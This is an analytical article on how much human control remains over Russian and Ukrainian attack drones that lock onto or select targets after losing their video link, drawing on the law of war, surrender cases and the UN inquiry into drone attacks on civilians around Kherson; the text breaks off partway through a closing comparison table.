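# Human oversight of drones that recognise and attack targets without a live video link

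## Video links, onboard recognition and the three levels of human control

Human oversight of an attack drone means that a person decides what the drone attacks, can follow the attack and can stop it. The first small attack drones were simple to oversee because a pilot watched live video from the drone's camera and steered by it until impact. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine no longer need the pilot for the last part of the flight. Onboard software tracks a target in the camera image, or in some designs finds one, and completes the attack after the operator has lost both the video and control of the drone. A commander, legal reviewer or investigator then has to work out how much of the attack a person still controlled. That depends on how the connection works, how it fails and what the software does without it.

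### The video link and why it fails

The simplest case is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, defines as a small, cheap, short-range aircraft that a pilot flies using a live onboard video feed. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine was making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, claims that drones of all kinds now account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

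An FPV drone's downlink sends the camera's video to the operator, usually overlaid with flight data such as battery charge and signal strength. The uplink carries the operator's commands for steering, throttle and, on drones that have the function, locking onto something or aborting. The two links often use different frequencies, and one can fail without the other. An operator who loses only the video can still send an abort command but can't see where the drone is heading, while one who loses only the uplink can watch but not intervene.

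Jamming, the best-known cause of failure, is radio noise that interferes with the drone's connection to its operator (Axe, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, 2026). The noise disrupts the receiver, and the receiver for commands is on the drone, so a jammer next to the target tends to cut the uplink first. Its effect grows as the drone approaches. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer's chief executive complained in the summer of 2024 that Russian forces had instead placed jammers along the front line, so drones had trouble staying connected from launch. There, an operator may lose the link before any target comes into view.

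The ground itself is the next obstacle. The radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and trees block them, and so in the end does the curve of the earth. Over smooth ground the greatest distance at which two antennas can reach each other, the radio horizon, is roughly

d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and the antenna heights h₁ and h₂ in metres. With the operator's antenna at 5 metres, a drone at 100 metres stays in reach out to about 50 kilometres, and a drone at 5 metres only to about 18. A drone that attacks a vehicle 30 kilometres away drops below the horizon at a height of some 25 metres, even if nobody is jamming it. Real terrain makes this happen earlier. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, gave this as the main reason why Russia put automatic lock on its fixed-wing Molniya drones in 2025, as Kohanets,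 in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*, reports: radio contact disappears near the ground, which is where the target is.

Distance also weakens the signal. In open air the received power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. Satellite terminals avoid this problem, but they cost too much for many one-way drones.

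Delay is a less obvious problem, because the link seems to work. The camera, picture compression, transmission and screen each take time. If these add up to 0.2 seconds and a command needs another 0.2 seconds to take effect, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels 11 metres during the combined delay. The operator therefore decides whether to steer or abort from an out-of-date picture, and the drone has moved further by the time it responds.

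Fibre-optic drones avoid most of these failures. They unreel a thin glass cable that carries the picture and commands as light. Radio noise and the horizon do not affect the cable, so the operator normally sees the target right up to impact. However, the cable's length limits the drone's range, and if the cable snags or breaks, the operator loses both the picture and control. According to ISW, Russian fibre-optic drones began to affect the battlefield in mid-2024, and both armies turned to the technology while target-tracking software was still unreliable. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who formerly chaired Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry had concentrated on software for the last stretch of the flight while Russia scaled up fibre-optic drones, which had proved far more effective. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield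 Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian fibre-optic drones attacking Ukrainian supply routes in 2026. At short range, therefore, jamming alone does not explain why an attack had to go ahead without a person watching.

### What the software does with the picture

Detection, classification, tracking and terminal guidance are separate jobs, and a drone may do some of them and not others.

Onboard recognition consists of detection and classification. Detection marks the parts of a camera frame that probably contain an object, usually with a box. Classification assigns the object in the box to one of the classes the software learned from example pictures, such as "truck" or "person", and attaches a score. Somebody has to set the minimum score, and the software ignores any box that falls below it. With a lower minimum, the software misses fewer real targets but accepts more false ones.

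How far an operator can trust a "military" label from recognition software depends on the mix of vehicles in the area. In a hypothetical example, the software correctly labels 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. On a road with 10 military and 90 civilian trucks, it would label about 9 or 10 military trucks and 4 or 5 civilian trucks as military. Although the software is 95 per cent accurate, roughly a third of the trucks it labels as military would be civilian.

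Once tracking software has locked onto an object, it looks for that object in each new frame, close to its last position. Terminal guidance uses that position to steer the drone. Neither job requires the software to know what the object is. According to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the pilot of an FPV drone usually selects something on the screen while there is still video, such as a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher, and the drone keeps flying at it even if the connection then falters. The newspaper compares this to the focus tracking on an ordinary camera.

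Autonomous navigation appeals to armies because it appears to get more drones to their targets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, put the share of drones that reached their target at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $70, gave the Kyiv Independent nearly the same figures for one brigade, but those results are preliminary and come from a seller.

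Reports vary widely on how far from the target the software can take over. CSIS gave an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. ISW cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, puts the distance at the final several hundred metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72. If the link drops when the software locks on, nobody is watching during that time, and a civilian could enter the camera's view.

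The most important distinction for judging oversight is between software that follows an object a person picked and software that recognises a class of object. In the first case, a person looked at a particular truck and judged it a target. In the second, a person at most decided beforehand that trucks in some area are targets, and the software found one. The classes that current software can recognise are coarse. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from cheap Ukrainian cameras can tell a tank from a human, but that the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved".

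In practice, it is not always clear whether the pilot or the software chose the target. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and lose it when the target drives through shadow. The Fourth Law's software recognises the target as an object and so keeps the lock under trees. Finding a recognition program in the wreckage therefore does not prove that the software chose the target, since it may only have helped track one the pilot chose. A drone can also hit something other than the target its pilot chose. ISW cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition (a one-way attack drone that can circle before it strikes), locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

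Software can also recognise a target before the operator does while the video link is still working. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian soldier told Мартищенко that the software detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square on it when a person might not see it. The soldier meant this as praise, but a reviewer would want to know what an operator who accepts such a square has checked.

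### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control a person has over an attack. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, and nobody can stop it.

These terms apply better to individual attacks than to drone models, because the same drone can work at more than one level. For example, Ukrainian units fly the American company Swift Beat's Bumblebee drone, which works with or without a pilot, including under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

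A lost link also affects the levels of human control differently. Approval requires the link only until the operator gives it, or not at all if the drone locks on before launch. Supervision on the loop requires a working link in both directions until impact. If the link drops during a supervised attack and the drone carries on, the human is out of the loop from then on, however the manual classifies the system. An FPV drone that loses its link after the pilot has locked it onto a vehicle is an in-between case, because a person approved the attack but nobody can now call it off. That person's knowledge ends with the last human view, the latest picture that somebody saw while still able to cancel the attack.

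The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which CSIS follows, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An FPV drone that flies itself to a target its pilot selected does not meet this definition. But CSIS found that Ukraine had no official definition and that Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned, so an "autonomous drone" in a press report may be one that selects its own targets or simply any drone.

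In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) draw a more useful distinction within what the industry calls "last mile" autonomy. Some weapons make the final choice of target themselves, within narrow limits set by people. Others have autonomous functions as a fallback if the operator loses contact. Wood and colleagues argue that the worries about both are mainly about reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes. That seems right as a summary, but the mistakes are of different kinds. A fallback that only holds a lock goes wrong when it slips off the target, while software that picks the target can go wrong even when it works as its makers intended, for example by correctly identifying a truck that is carrying civilians.

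The law of war, or international humanitarian law, is the standard for judging these drones and the human control over them. The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

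### Deployment in Ukraine and Russia

In early June 2025 ISW judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used drones with artificial intelligence on the battlefield at scale. Most of the drones it found used machine vision to store the image of a target and follow it, but a person still had to select the target. Russia had announced serial production of one such drone, the Tyuvik, in May. Ukraine had bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 by CSIS's count, out of nearly 2 million it built that year.

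The same ISW assessment included an exception. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator authorising the strike. This was a large number for a trial, though small compared with the total number of FPV drones.

Terminal guidance onto a target that an operator has chosen is now routine. According to Axe, Ukraine began using it on a large scale on FPV drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. The Kyiv Independent calls it fairly standard on FPV drones. In Russia's drones, it spread from the Lancet to the Molniya and the long-range Shahed. In *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*, Litnarovych (2025) describes wreckage from June 2025 with a camera, a machine-vision module and a radio modem through which an operator could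 steer the drone from up to 150 kilometres away.

The Ukrainian middle-strike drones are harder to assign to one of the three levels of human control. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), calls them semi-autonomous and counts 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The best known is the American-made Hornet. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI for guidance and targeting.

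In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry explained how targets are picked in those strikes, as summarised in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies the drone to a designated target grid, where the onboard system takes over, looks for military equipment, automatically marks a valid target once it recognises one, and dives. The summary does not mention the operator confirming the target. Yet Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation from August, states that until then machine vision had been used at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen. Both accounts can be true if Hornet operators normally confirm the marked target while they still have video. If they do not, software was already commonly selecting targets within a grid by the summer of 2026, on the Ukrainian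 side as well as the Russian.

Weapons that search for a target with no link at all are rarer, and the clearest evidence of them comes from Russian drones. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that a V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects targets independently, was intercepted in October 2025, and that the Geran-4, which does the same, appeared in 2026. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza, it flew in a group of about six drones that sent out no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators believe that a person programmed the destination and that the software picked the final aim point, such as a propane tank. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts think these were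 the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

Fedorov said Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea, with no deaths reported by August. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that a Ukrainian manufacturer has also confirmed a one-off test with ten quadcopters in 2024.

Russian trials had reached Kyiv by 2 December 2026, when Russian forces struck the city with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, writes Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, and that the systems run on single-board computers costing about $100. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* treats automatic lock and guidance after link loss as established Russian practice, but attributes reports of drones and cruise missiles that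 choose their own targets to Ukrainian intelligence. It is not publicly known how many of the drones used against Kyiv could choose their own targets. Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Ukraine's president, told the Financial Times that when such a drone is jammed, its standard program keeps it looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, according to the Ukrainian article *Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*.

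## Working out what the operator can see and cancel during the flight

The downlink and the uplink can fail separately, so an operator may be able to see an attack without being able to cancel it, or the reverse. The two links therefore have to be checked separately. For example, a recording that runs up to the moment of impact proves that the drone was still sending pictures, but not that anyone could have cancelled the attack.

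### The four combinations

| State | Downlink | Uplink | What a person can still responsibly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and cancel | works | works | Keep checking the target and abort if something changes |
| See only | works | lost | Hold back other drones, warn people, report what the drone hit |
| Cancel only | lost | works | Abort, unless somebody else still has the target in view |
| Neither | lost | lost | Nothing in this attack; only decisions made earlier still count |

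Even when both links work, the operator can't cancel the attack in the last few seconds before impact. Ukrainian FPV pilots face a signal delay of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 50 to 75 metres in that time. If a child runs up to the target when the drone is 40 metres away, an abort command sent then will arrive too late.

The drone also has to accept an abort command after it locks onto a target. CSIS describes the VGI-9, a targeting system that drone makers said was among the most widely used in Ukraine. With this system, a pilot who still has a connection after lock can make small corrections, for instance to hit a thinly armoured part of a tank. CSIS says elsewhere that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, but making small course corrections gives an operator much less control than being able to abort the attack.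 A reviewer should ask the unit or the manufacturer which commands the drone accepts after lock.

Footage from a Ukrainian FPV drone appears to show the see-only state. Russian forces reportedly intercepted the drone's video signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. Early in the video, a signal-loss warning appears several times while the picture continues. At 56 seconds, a menu appears and the drone waits for someone to confirm the target. Six seconds later, the on-screen word "Aim" changes to "Attacking", and the drone flies itself to the locked point. The warning probably refers to the uplink, since the command receiver is on the drone. However, the footage shows what the Russians received, and the Ukrainian pilot may not have had the same picture throughout.

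An operator who can see an attack but not cancel it can still act on what they see. They can call off a second drone heading for the same target, or report that the first drone hit an ambulance and not the truck beside it.

In the cancel-only state, the operator has no picture and so learns nothing new that would justify either aborting or carrying on. The cautious rule is to abort after a short, agreed time unless another source, such as a second drone, still shows the target. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way*, an early report on Ukrainian drones of this kind, discusses a strike on a Russian tank that another drone filmed. The filming drone was too far away to show any details of the attacking one, so a view from that distance might confirm that the tank was still there but miss a person climbing out of it.

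Long-range attacks with Ukraine's Lyutyi drone often proceed without video, although a person still steers the final approach, according to an operator who spoke to CSIS about a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Analysts give the operator a plan of 15 to 20 pages with satellite images and details of the air defences. For a fixed target such as an oil refinery, this may be enough to establish that the drone is attacking the right place, but it doesn't show who is working there that night.

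### One flight from launch to impact

According to CSIS's account of the VGI-9, the pilot flies the drone by live video after launch. The screen shows an enlarged part of the picture in one corner and readings of how badly jamming is affecting the connection. At this stage the pilot can both see and cancel, and cancelling is easy because the drone is not yet attacking anything.

On the way, the drone may have to cross a jammed area. The VGI-9 has a mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out. During this stretch, the pilot may be unable to see or cancel what the drone is doing. But there is no target yet, and both abilities can return, so losing them here matters much less than losing them for the same length of time after the drone has locked onto a target.

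In the target area, the pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. The software then takes over the steering. Locking does not cut the uplink or the downlink. If both links hold, the pilot can keep watching and can abort if the drone accepts the command. An investigator therefore needs to know when the lock was activated and when each link was lost.

The links usually fail close to the target. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone flying at 25 metres a second crosses that distance in 8 to 12 seconds. The uplink tends to fail first, and the video cuts out when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. The War Zone notes that FPV video often turns patchy or cuts out just before impact.

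This is a bad moment to lose the picture, because small details only become visible at close range. For example, if a camera has a picture 640 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres at a distance of 500 metres, so a standing person is roughly one pixel tall. At 50 metres the same person is about 11 pixels tall, which may be enough to make out raised arms, but the drone is then two seconds from impact. A sharper camera or a narrower lens gives the operator more time. Enlarging part of the picture on the screen makes it easier to look at but adds no detail.

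An operator may have had a live picture at the moment of lock and still been unable to tell whether the person in it was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Anyone reviewing the attack should look at the picture at the size and quality the operator saw, not at a cleaned-up still.

### The age of the last human view

The last human view ends when either link fails for good, whichever happens first. Its age at impact is therefore

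A = t(impact) − min[t(downlink lost), t(uplink lost)]

plus the delay with which the picture reached the screen. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second locks at 500 metres, loses its uplink at 300 metres and its downlink at 50 metres. The operator watches for 18 of the last 20 seconds. The last human view is nevertheless 12 seconds old at impact, because for the final 300 metres nobody could act on what the screen showed.

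The table below uses simpler, illustrative cases. In the first two rows, the drone flies straight at the target at 25 metres a second, and both links fail the moment it locks on. In the last row, the drone searches or circles for ten minutes without a link. The walker moves at 1.4 metres a second and the car at 50 kilometres an hour.

| Case | Age of the last human view | Distance a walker covers | Distance a car covers | Area from which a walker could reach the target |
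|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock at 500 metres | 20 seconds | 28 metres | about 280 metres | 0.25 hectares |
| Lock at 2 kilometres | 80 seconds | 112 metres | 1.1 kilometres | 4 hectares |
| Ten minutes without a link | 600 seconds | 840 metres | 8.3 kilometres | 220 hectares |

The last column matters most for judging what the operator knew. The area from which somebody could have walked up to the target grows with the square of the time since the operator's last view, so a view four times as old leaves sixteen times as much ground. An operator who locks at 500 metres might reasonably have looked over the ground within 28 metres of the target, while locking at 2 kilometres would mean checking four hectares from much further away. After ten minutes, the old picture gives almost no information about who is near the target, though it may still correctly identify a fixed target such as a bridge.

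Even a short time without a view can be unsafe, because the calculation covers people walking in the open but not anyone already hidden nearby. Somebody inside a house five metres from the target can reach it in under four seconds. Twenty seconds without a view may be tolerable for an isolated gun position in a field but a serious problem on a village street.

### What a person might notice and the software might not

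A target can surrender during those seconds. The law of war protects people as soon as they clearly show that they are surrendering, as well as people too badly wounded to fight, and an attacker who notices must call off the attack. Raising the hands changes a person's outline only slightly, and good tracking software keeps following a target that crouches, turns or raises its arms. Better tracking therefore makes the drone more likely to follow someone who is surrendering.

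The same problem arises with wounded soldiers. A soldier lying still may be hiding, firing from the ground or bleeding to death, and a person watching for several seconds can sometimes tell which. Software that only recognises the class "person" cannot distinguish these cases. If a civilian walks up to a truck that the software has locked onto, the software may not respond, because it steers by the truck.

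*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses a broad version of this objection, in which critics argue that autonomous weapons cannot pick up the subtle cues that separate a fighting soldier from a civilian or someone trying to surrender. The article accepts that these limitations are real but still regards modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare. Much depends on which weapon they are compared with. An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either, and armies lawfully fire shells every day. But a pilot can turn away an FPV drone with a working link when someone raises their hands, and that safeguard is lost when software replaces the pilot for the last part of the flight.

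The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that a weapon's inability to recognise surrender does not rule out using it ethically if targets have only a limited opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. Weapons that operate for long periods before impact will remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably. This fits the table above, since a drone that circles for ten minutes raises a much bigger problem than one out of contact for 20 seconds.

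Attack drones complicate Sparrow's argument. A soldier rarely has the chance to surrender to an incoming shell, but can often see or hear a drone coming, and its approach may prompt a surrender. If so, surrender is most likely in the final seconds, when the link is also most likely to fail.

### Tracking errors after lock

A person watching might also notice that the drone is no longer following the chosen object. Simple trackers are known to work poorly in shadow, but the other public evidence on how this happens is mostly single cases, such as the Lancet-3 that swerved into debris.

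A field test in western Ukraine produced a different kind of error. A V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car used as a practice target, and a cheap attack drone called the D4 had to find the car from those pictures. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, the Kyiv Independent reports. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected itself and reached the car. The test demonstrated the drone's persistence, but it is less reassuring about oversight, because a pedestrian can walk nearly 1.7 kilometres in 20 minutes, and without a link nobody could have known whether the drone was lost or about to recover.

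Sometimes the drone hits the right object but misses the intended part of it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. The maker of another Ukrainian system, ZIR, gives a precision of roughly 90 centimetres. Neither measure covers the case in which the lock has moved to another vehicle, when the drone may hit the wrong target very precisely.

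CSIS reports success rates of 70 to 80 per cent for autonomous navigation. The other 20 to 30 per cent of drones failed to reach their target, but the figures do not separate those that crashed in an empty field from those that struck something else. A legal reviewer would want separate figures for these, and for how often a drone's lock jumped to another object when two similar vehicles passed each other or when smoke or a tree briefly hid the target.

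Some drones that carry on without a link are not tracking a target. The War Zone points out that an autopilot may just hold the last course, which can work against a stationary target. If the target drives away, the drone hits whatever is now in its path. A manufacturer or unit may call both tracking and holding a course "terminal guidance", so a reviewer has to ask whether the drone was still measuring the target's position after the link failed or only flying towards the target's last known position.

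### Surrenders to drones that somebody was watching

Soldiers have surrendered to drones often enough that Ukraine has set up a procedure for it. Its "I Want to Live" project started in September 2022 to encourage Russian soldiers to surrender, and the Ukrainian military has used drones to guide them, according to Articles of War's *The "I Want to Live" Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023). 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* reports that Russian soldiers could arrange a time by text message, wait for a drone and follow it away from the front line.

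*How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022) reproduces the army's instructions, which tell surrendering soldiers to make eye contact with the drone and raise their arms. The drone moves up and down a few metres in reply, then flies at walking pace towards Ukrainian troops. If its battery runs low, it flies home, and the soldiers should wait for another drone and repeat the signal. A Ukrainian aerial scout told Kyiv Post that an operator can also "nod" or "shake" the camera to answer yes or no.

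All of this requires a working downlink and uplink. It also works best with a reconnaissance drone such as the Chinese-made Mavic, which can hover and come back. An FPV attack drone usually arrives at speed on a one-way flight, so a reviewer can learn more about the pilot's ability to cancel from cases in which a pilot abandoned an attack.

On 17 June 2025 an FPV pilot of Ukraine's 414th Brigade was attacking a Russian soldier when the man raised his hands. The pilot broke off the attack and used the drone to escort him to Ukrainian positions, where infantry from a neighbouring unit took him prisoner, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* (2025). It was the brigade's first capture with an FPV drone. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone* describes a soldier who saw an FPV drone approaching, threw away his weapon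 and signalled that he wanted to surrender. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade used the drone to guide him out of the trees, and a Mavic took over watching him. The brigade called the case unusual because soldiers normally surrender to Mavics or similar drones.

Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to FPV Drone Operated by Ukraine's 31st Brigade* describes another case in which wounds played a part. A crew from the brigade had orders to attack two Russian soldiers in the village of Novosilka. A neighbouring unit killed one. The first drone strike injured the other, and the crew then captured him with an FPV drone.

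These accounts establish that a pilot can recognise surrender through an FPV camera and turn the drone away in time. They cannot show how often operators spare people, because they come from the Ukrainian brigades involved, which have good reason to publish videos of mercy but no reason to publish videos of a pilot ignoring raised hands. If the 414th Brigade's drone had locked onto the soldier and lost its uplink a few seconds earlier, the pilot could have watched the attack but not cancelled it. The soldier would probably not have known this, since an approaching drone gives no sign of whether anybody can still call it off.

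### The Kherson attacks

Live video does not necessarily protect people, as the attacks on civilians around Kherson in southern Ukraine show. The most detailed account is *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the United Nations Human Rights Council set up in 2022. The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 public videos, 124 of which it matched to exact locations.

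From July 2024, Russian operators attacked people on the opposite bank of the Dnipro River as they walked, cycled, waited for buses or drove to work. The operators mostly used commercial drones they had modified to drop explosives. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the Commission identified no soldiers or military equipment at the times and places of the incidents it investigated. The operators had a clear view of their victims, and the Commission concluded that they knew they were attacking civilians.

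Several of the attacks are unlikely to have been mistakes. A drone followed a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle and dropped an explosive near her as she tried to get away. Another stopped above a man hiding under a tree and released its explosive just after he jumped aside. In some attacks on cars, operators waited until the passengers opened the doors, which probably made the blast more deadly. Following, waiting and choosing the moment of release all require a picture and working commands, so these operators were in the see-and-cancel state and had as much control as the technology offers.

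Five months later, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported that the attacks extended along more than 300 kilometres of the river. Local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. Drones often hovered for long periods before they struck, and one woman said she had stopped hanging out her laundry because it would show that somebody lived there. All the types of short-range drone involved had live-streaming cameras, which the Commission said left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". The Commission found that the attacks amounted to war crimes and to the crime against humanity of murder. It could not reach a conclusion on Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, because it had no access and Russia did not answer its questions.

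The drones that the Commission lists include the fixed-wing Molniya, on which Russia began to install automatic lock in 2025. A camera on such a drone does not by itself prove that somebody was watching at the end of the flight. This hardly matters for the overall pattern, because hundreds of videos show operators pursuing people. But in a future case about a single Molniya attack, an investigator would first have to establish when the operator last had a picture and could still abort.

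Live video has also failed to protect people outside Kherson. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Russian drone footage in which a voice says that a Ukrainian soldier is wounded, orders others to shoot him and tells them to take no prisoners. A Russian soldier then throws a grenade into the dugout where the wounded man had crawled. The organisation's experts found no sign of tampering. In October 2025, Ukraine's Southern Defence Forces reported that a Russian drone operator had killed a Russian soldier who was trying to surrender (Euromaidan Press, *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine*, 2025). If that account is right, the operator may well have attacked because of what the video showed.

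A video link therefore makes restraint possible but does not ensure it. The pilot of the 414th Brigade and the operators across the river from Kherson had a similar view and similar power to stop an attack. Whether they used that power depended on their intentions, their orders and whether they expected to be punished. The Commission found no sign that the Russian authorities had tried to stop the attacks.

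Drones guided by software would not necessarily have harmed fewer people in Kherson. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units announced that any transport in a "red zone" was a legitimate target. A unit with that policy could load "vehicle" as a target class and send the drones without a link, and no operator could then refuse at the last moment. Casualty figures do not yet show whether drones harm more civilians with or without a video link. Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), but those totals do not separate attacks that an operator watched to the end from attacks that nobody could see or cancel.

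## Finding where a person chooses the target: lock-on before and after launch

A person can choose a target without controlling the rest of the attack, as when a soldier picks out one tank and then has no further say over the missile. An operator with perfect video, on the other hand, may only be watching software pick a truck. Engineers distinguish lock-on before launch from lock-on after launch, but these terms refer only to when the weapon acquired its target. They aren't enough to determine who chose it, because lock-on after launch covers three quite different ways of working.

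### Lock-on before launch

The Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile that Ukraine has used since the start of the full-scale invasion, locks on before launch. The gunner picks out a tank through a sight with a thermal camera, and the missile's infrared seeker locks onto that tank while the missile is still in its tube. After launch the missile steers itself with no link to the gunner, who can take cover at once but can't call it back.

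When choosing the target, the gunner is looking at the tank that the missile will attack. The gunner can see whether the tank is moving and whether people are standing in the open beside it, and usually knows where friendly troops are. But at long range, a thermal picture may show a tracked vehicle with a turret and not which army it belongs to, which is a problem in a war where both armies drive T-72s.

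A Javelin gunner can't know what will happen during the missile's flight, which takes roughly 15 seconds over 2 kilometres. The crew might climb out of the tank, or somebody 20 metres away might walk up to it. Armies have accepted this gap between launch and impact for decades, and it is about as long as the 20 seconds that an FPV drone needs to reach a target it locked onto from 500 metres. The argument that such a drone has escaped human control because its link failed after lock would also apply to the Javelin, unless the two weapons differ in some other relevant way.

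### Lock-on after launch

Some weapons lock on after launch, when an operator picks an object over the link. The Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, works this way. According to The War Zone, it can fly itself to a target once an operator has designated one, which helps when the target is moving or the drone drops too low for the radio signal.

Like the Switchblade, the Ukrainian "last-mile" drone locks on in flight, but to an object the pilot has picked on the screen. In terms of who chose the target, it is therefore much closer to the Javelin than to a drone that selects its own. The pilot has one advantage over the Javelin gunner, because the drone carries the camera to within a few hundred metres of the target before the pilot has to choose. However, the picture is often worse, since most of these drones carry cheap analogue cameras.

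Other weapons search a small area for one target that a person already knows about. Many cruise missiles do this, including the British-French Storm Shadow. Before launch, planners load a single target or a short list of alternates. Near the end of its flight, the missile compares the view from its infrared camera with stored images, then attacks if the match is good enough and aborts if not. A planner has therefore chosen the target, perhaps days before the strike and from satellite pictures. The War Zone notes that, because of these built-in restrictions, such missiles have avoided the moral scrutiny that autonomous weapons receive. This seems fair for a bridge, which doesn't move and rarely has a similar bridge beside it, but less fair for vehicles.

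In the field test in western Ukraine, a D4 attack drone also had to search for a known target, a civilian car shown in another drone's photographs. In last-mile targeting, a pilot locks an FPV drone onto an object in its live picture, whereas the D4 has to find the car again by itself and could settle on a similar one parked nearby. The Kyiv Independent wrote that the D4's approach would effectively stretch last-mile targeting to a hundred kilometres or more, but this comparison understates the difference between them.

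Weapons that search a wide area for any object of a given class leave the most to software. The best-known example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes how it works. A unit can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is, or whether there is one. The Harpy circles, listens for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. It dives when it finds a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People choose the class of radar, the search area and how close a match must be, but not the particular radar that is attacked.

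Sari's other example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with a mode that matches camera images against the learned appearance of a type of target. Identifying a military target this way is harder than by its radar signal. A signal from an air-defence system is good evidence that the emitter is military, although it doesn't show whether civilians live nearby. The shape of a truck is much weaker evidence. The Ukrainian middle-strike drones would belong in this group if, as the defence ministry's description suggests, they select equipment to attack within a grid without an operator confirming the choice.

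| Weapon | Locks on | What a person specified | Who chose the object it hits | What the last human view shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin | before launch | one tank | the gunner | that tank, seconds before impact |
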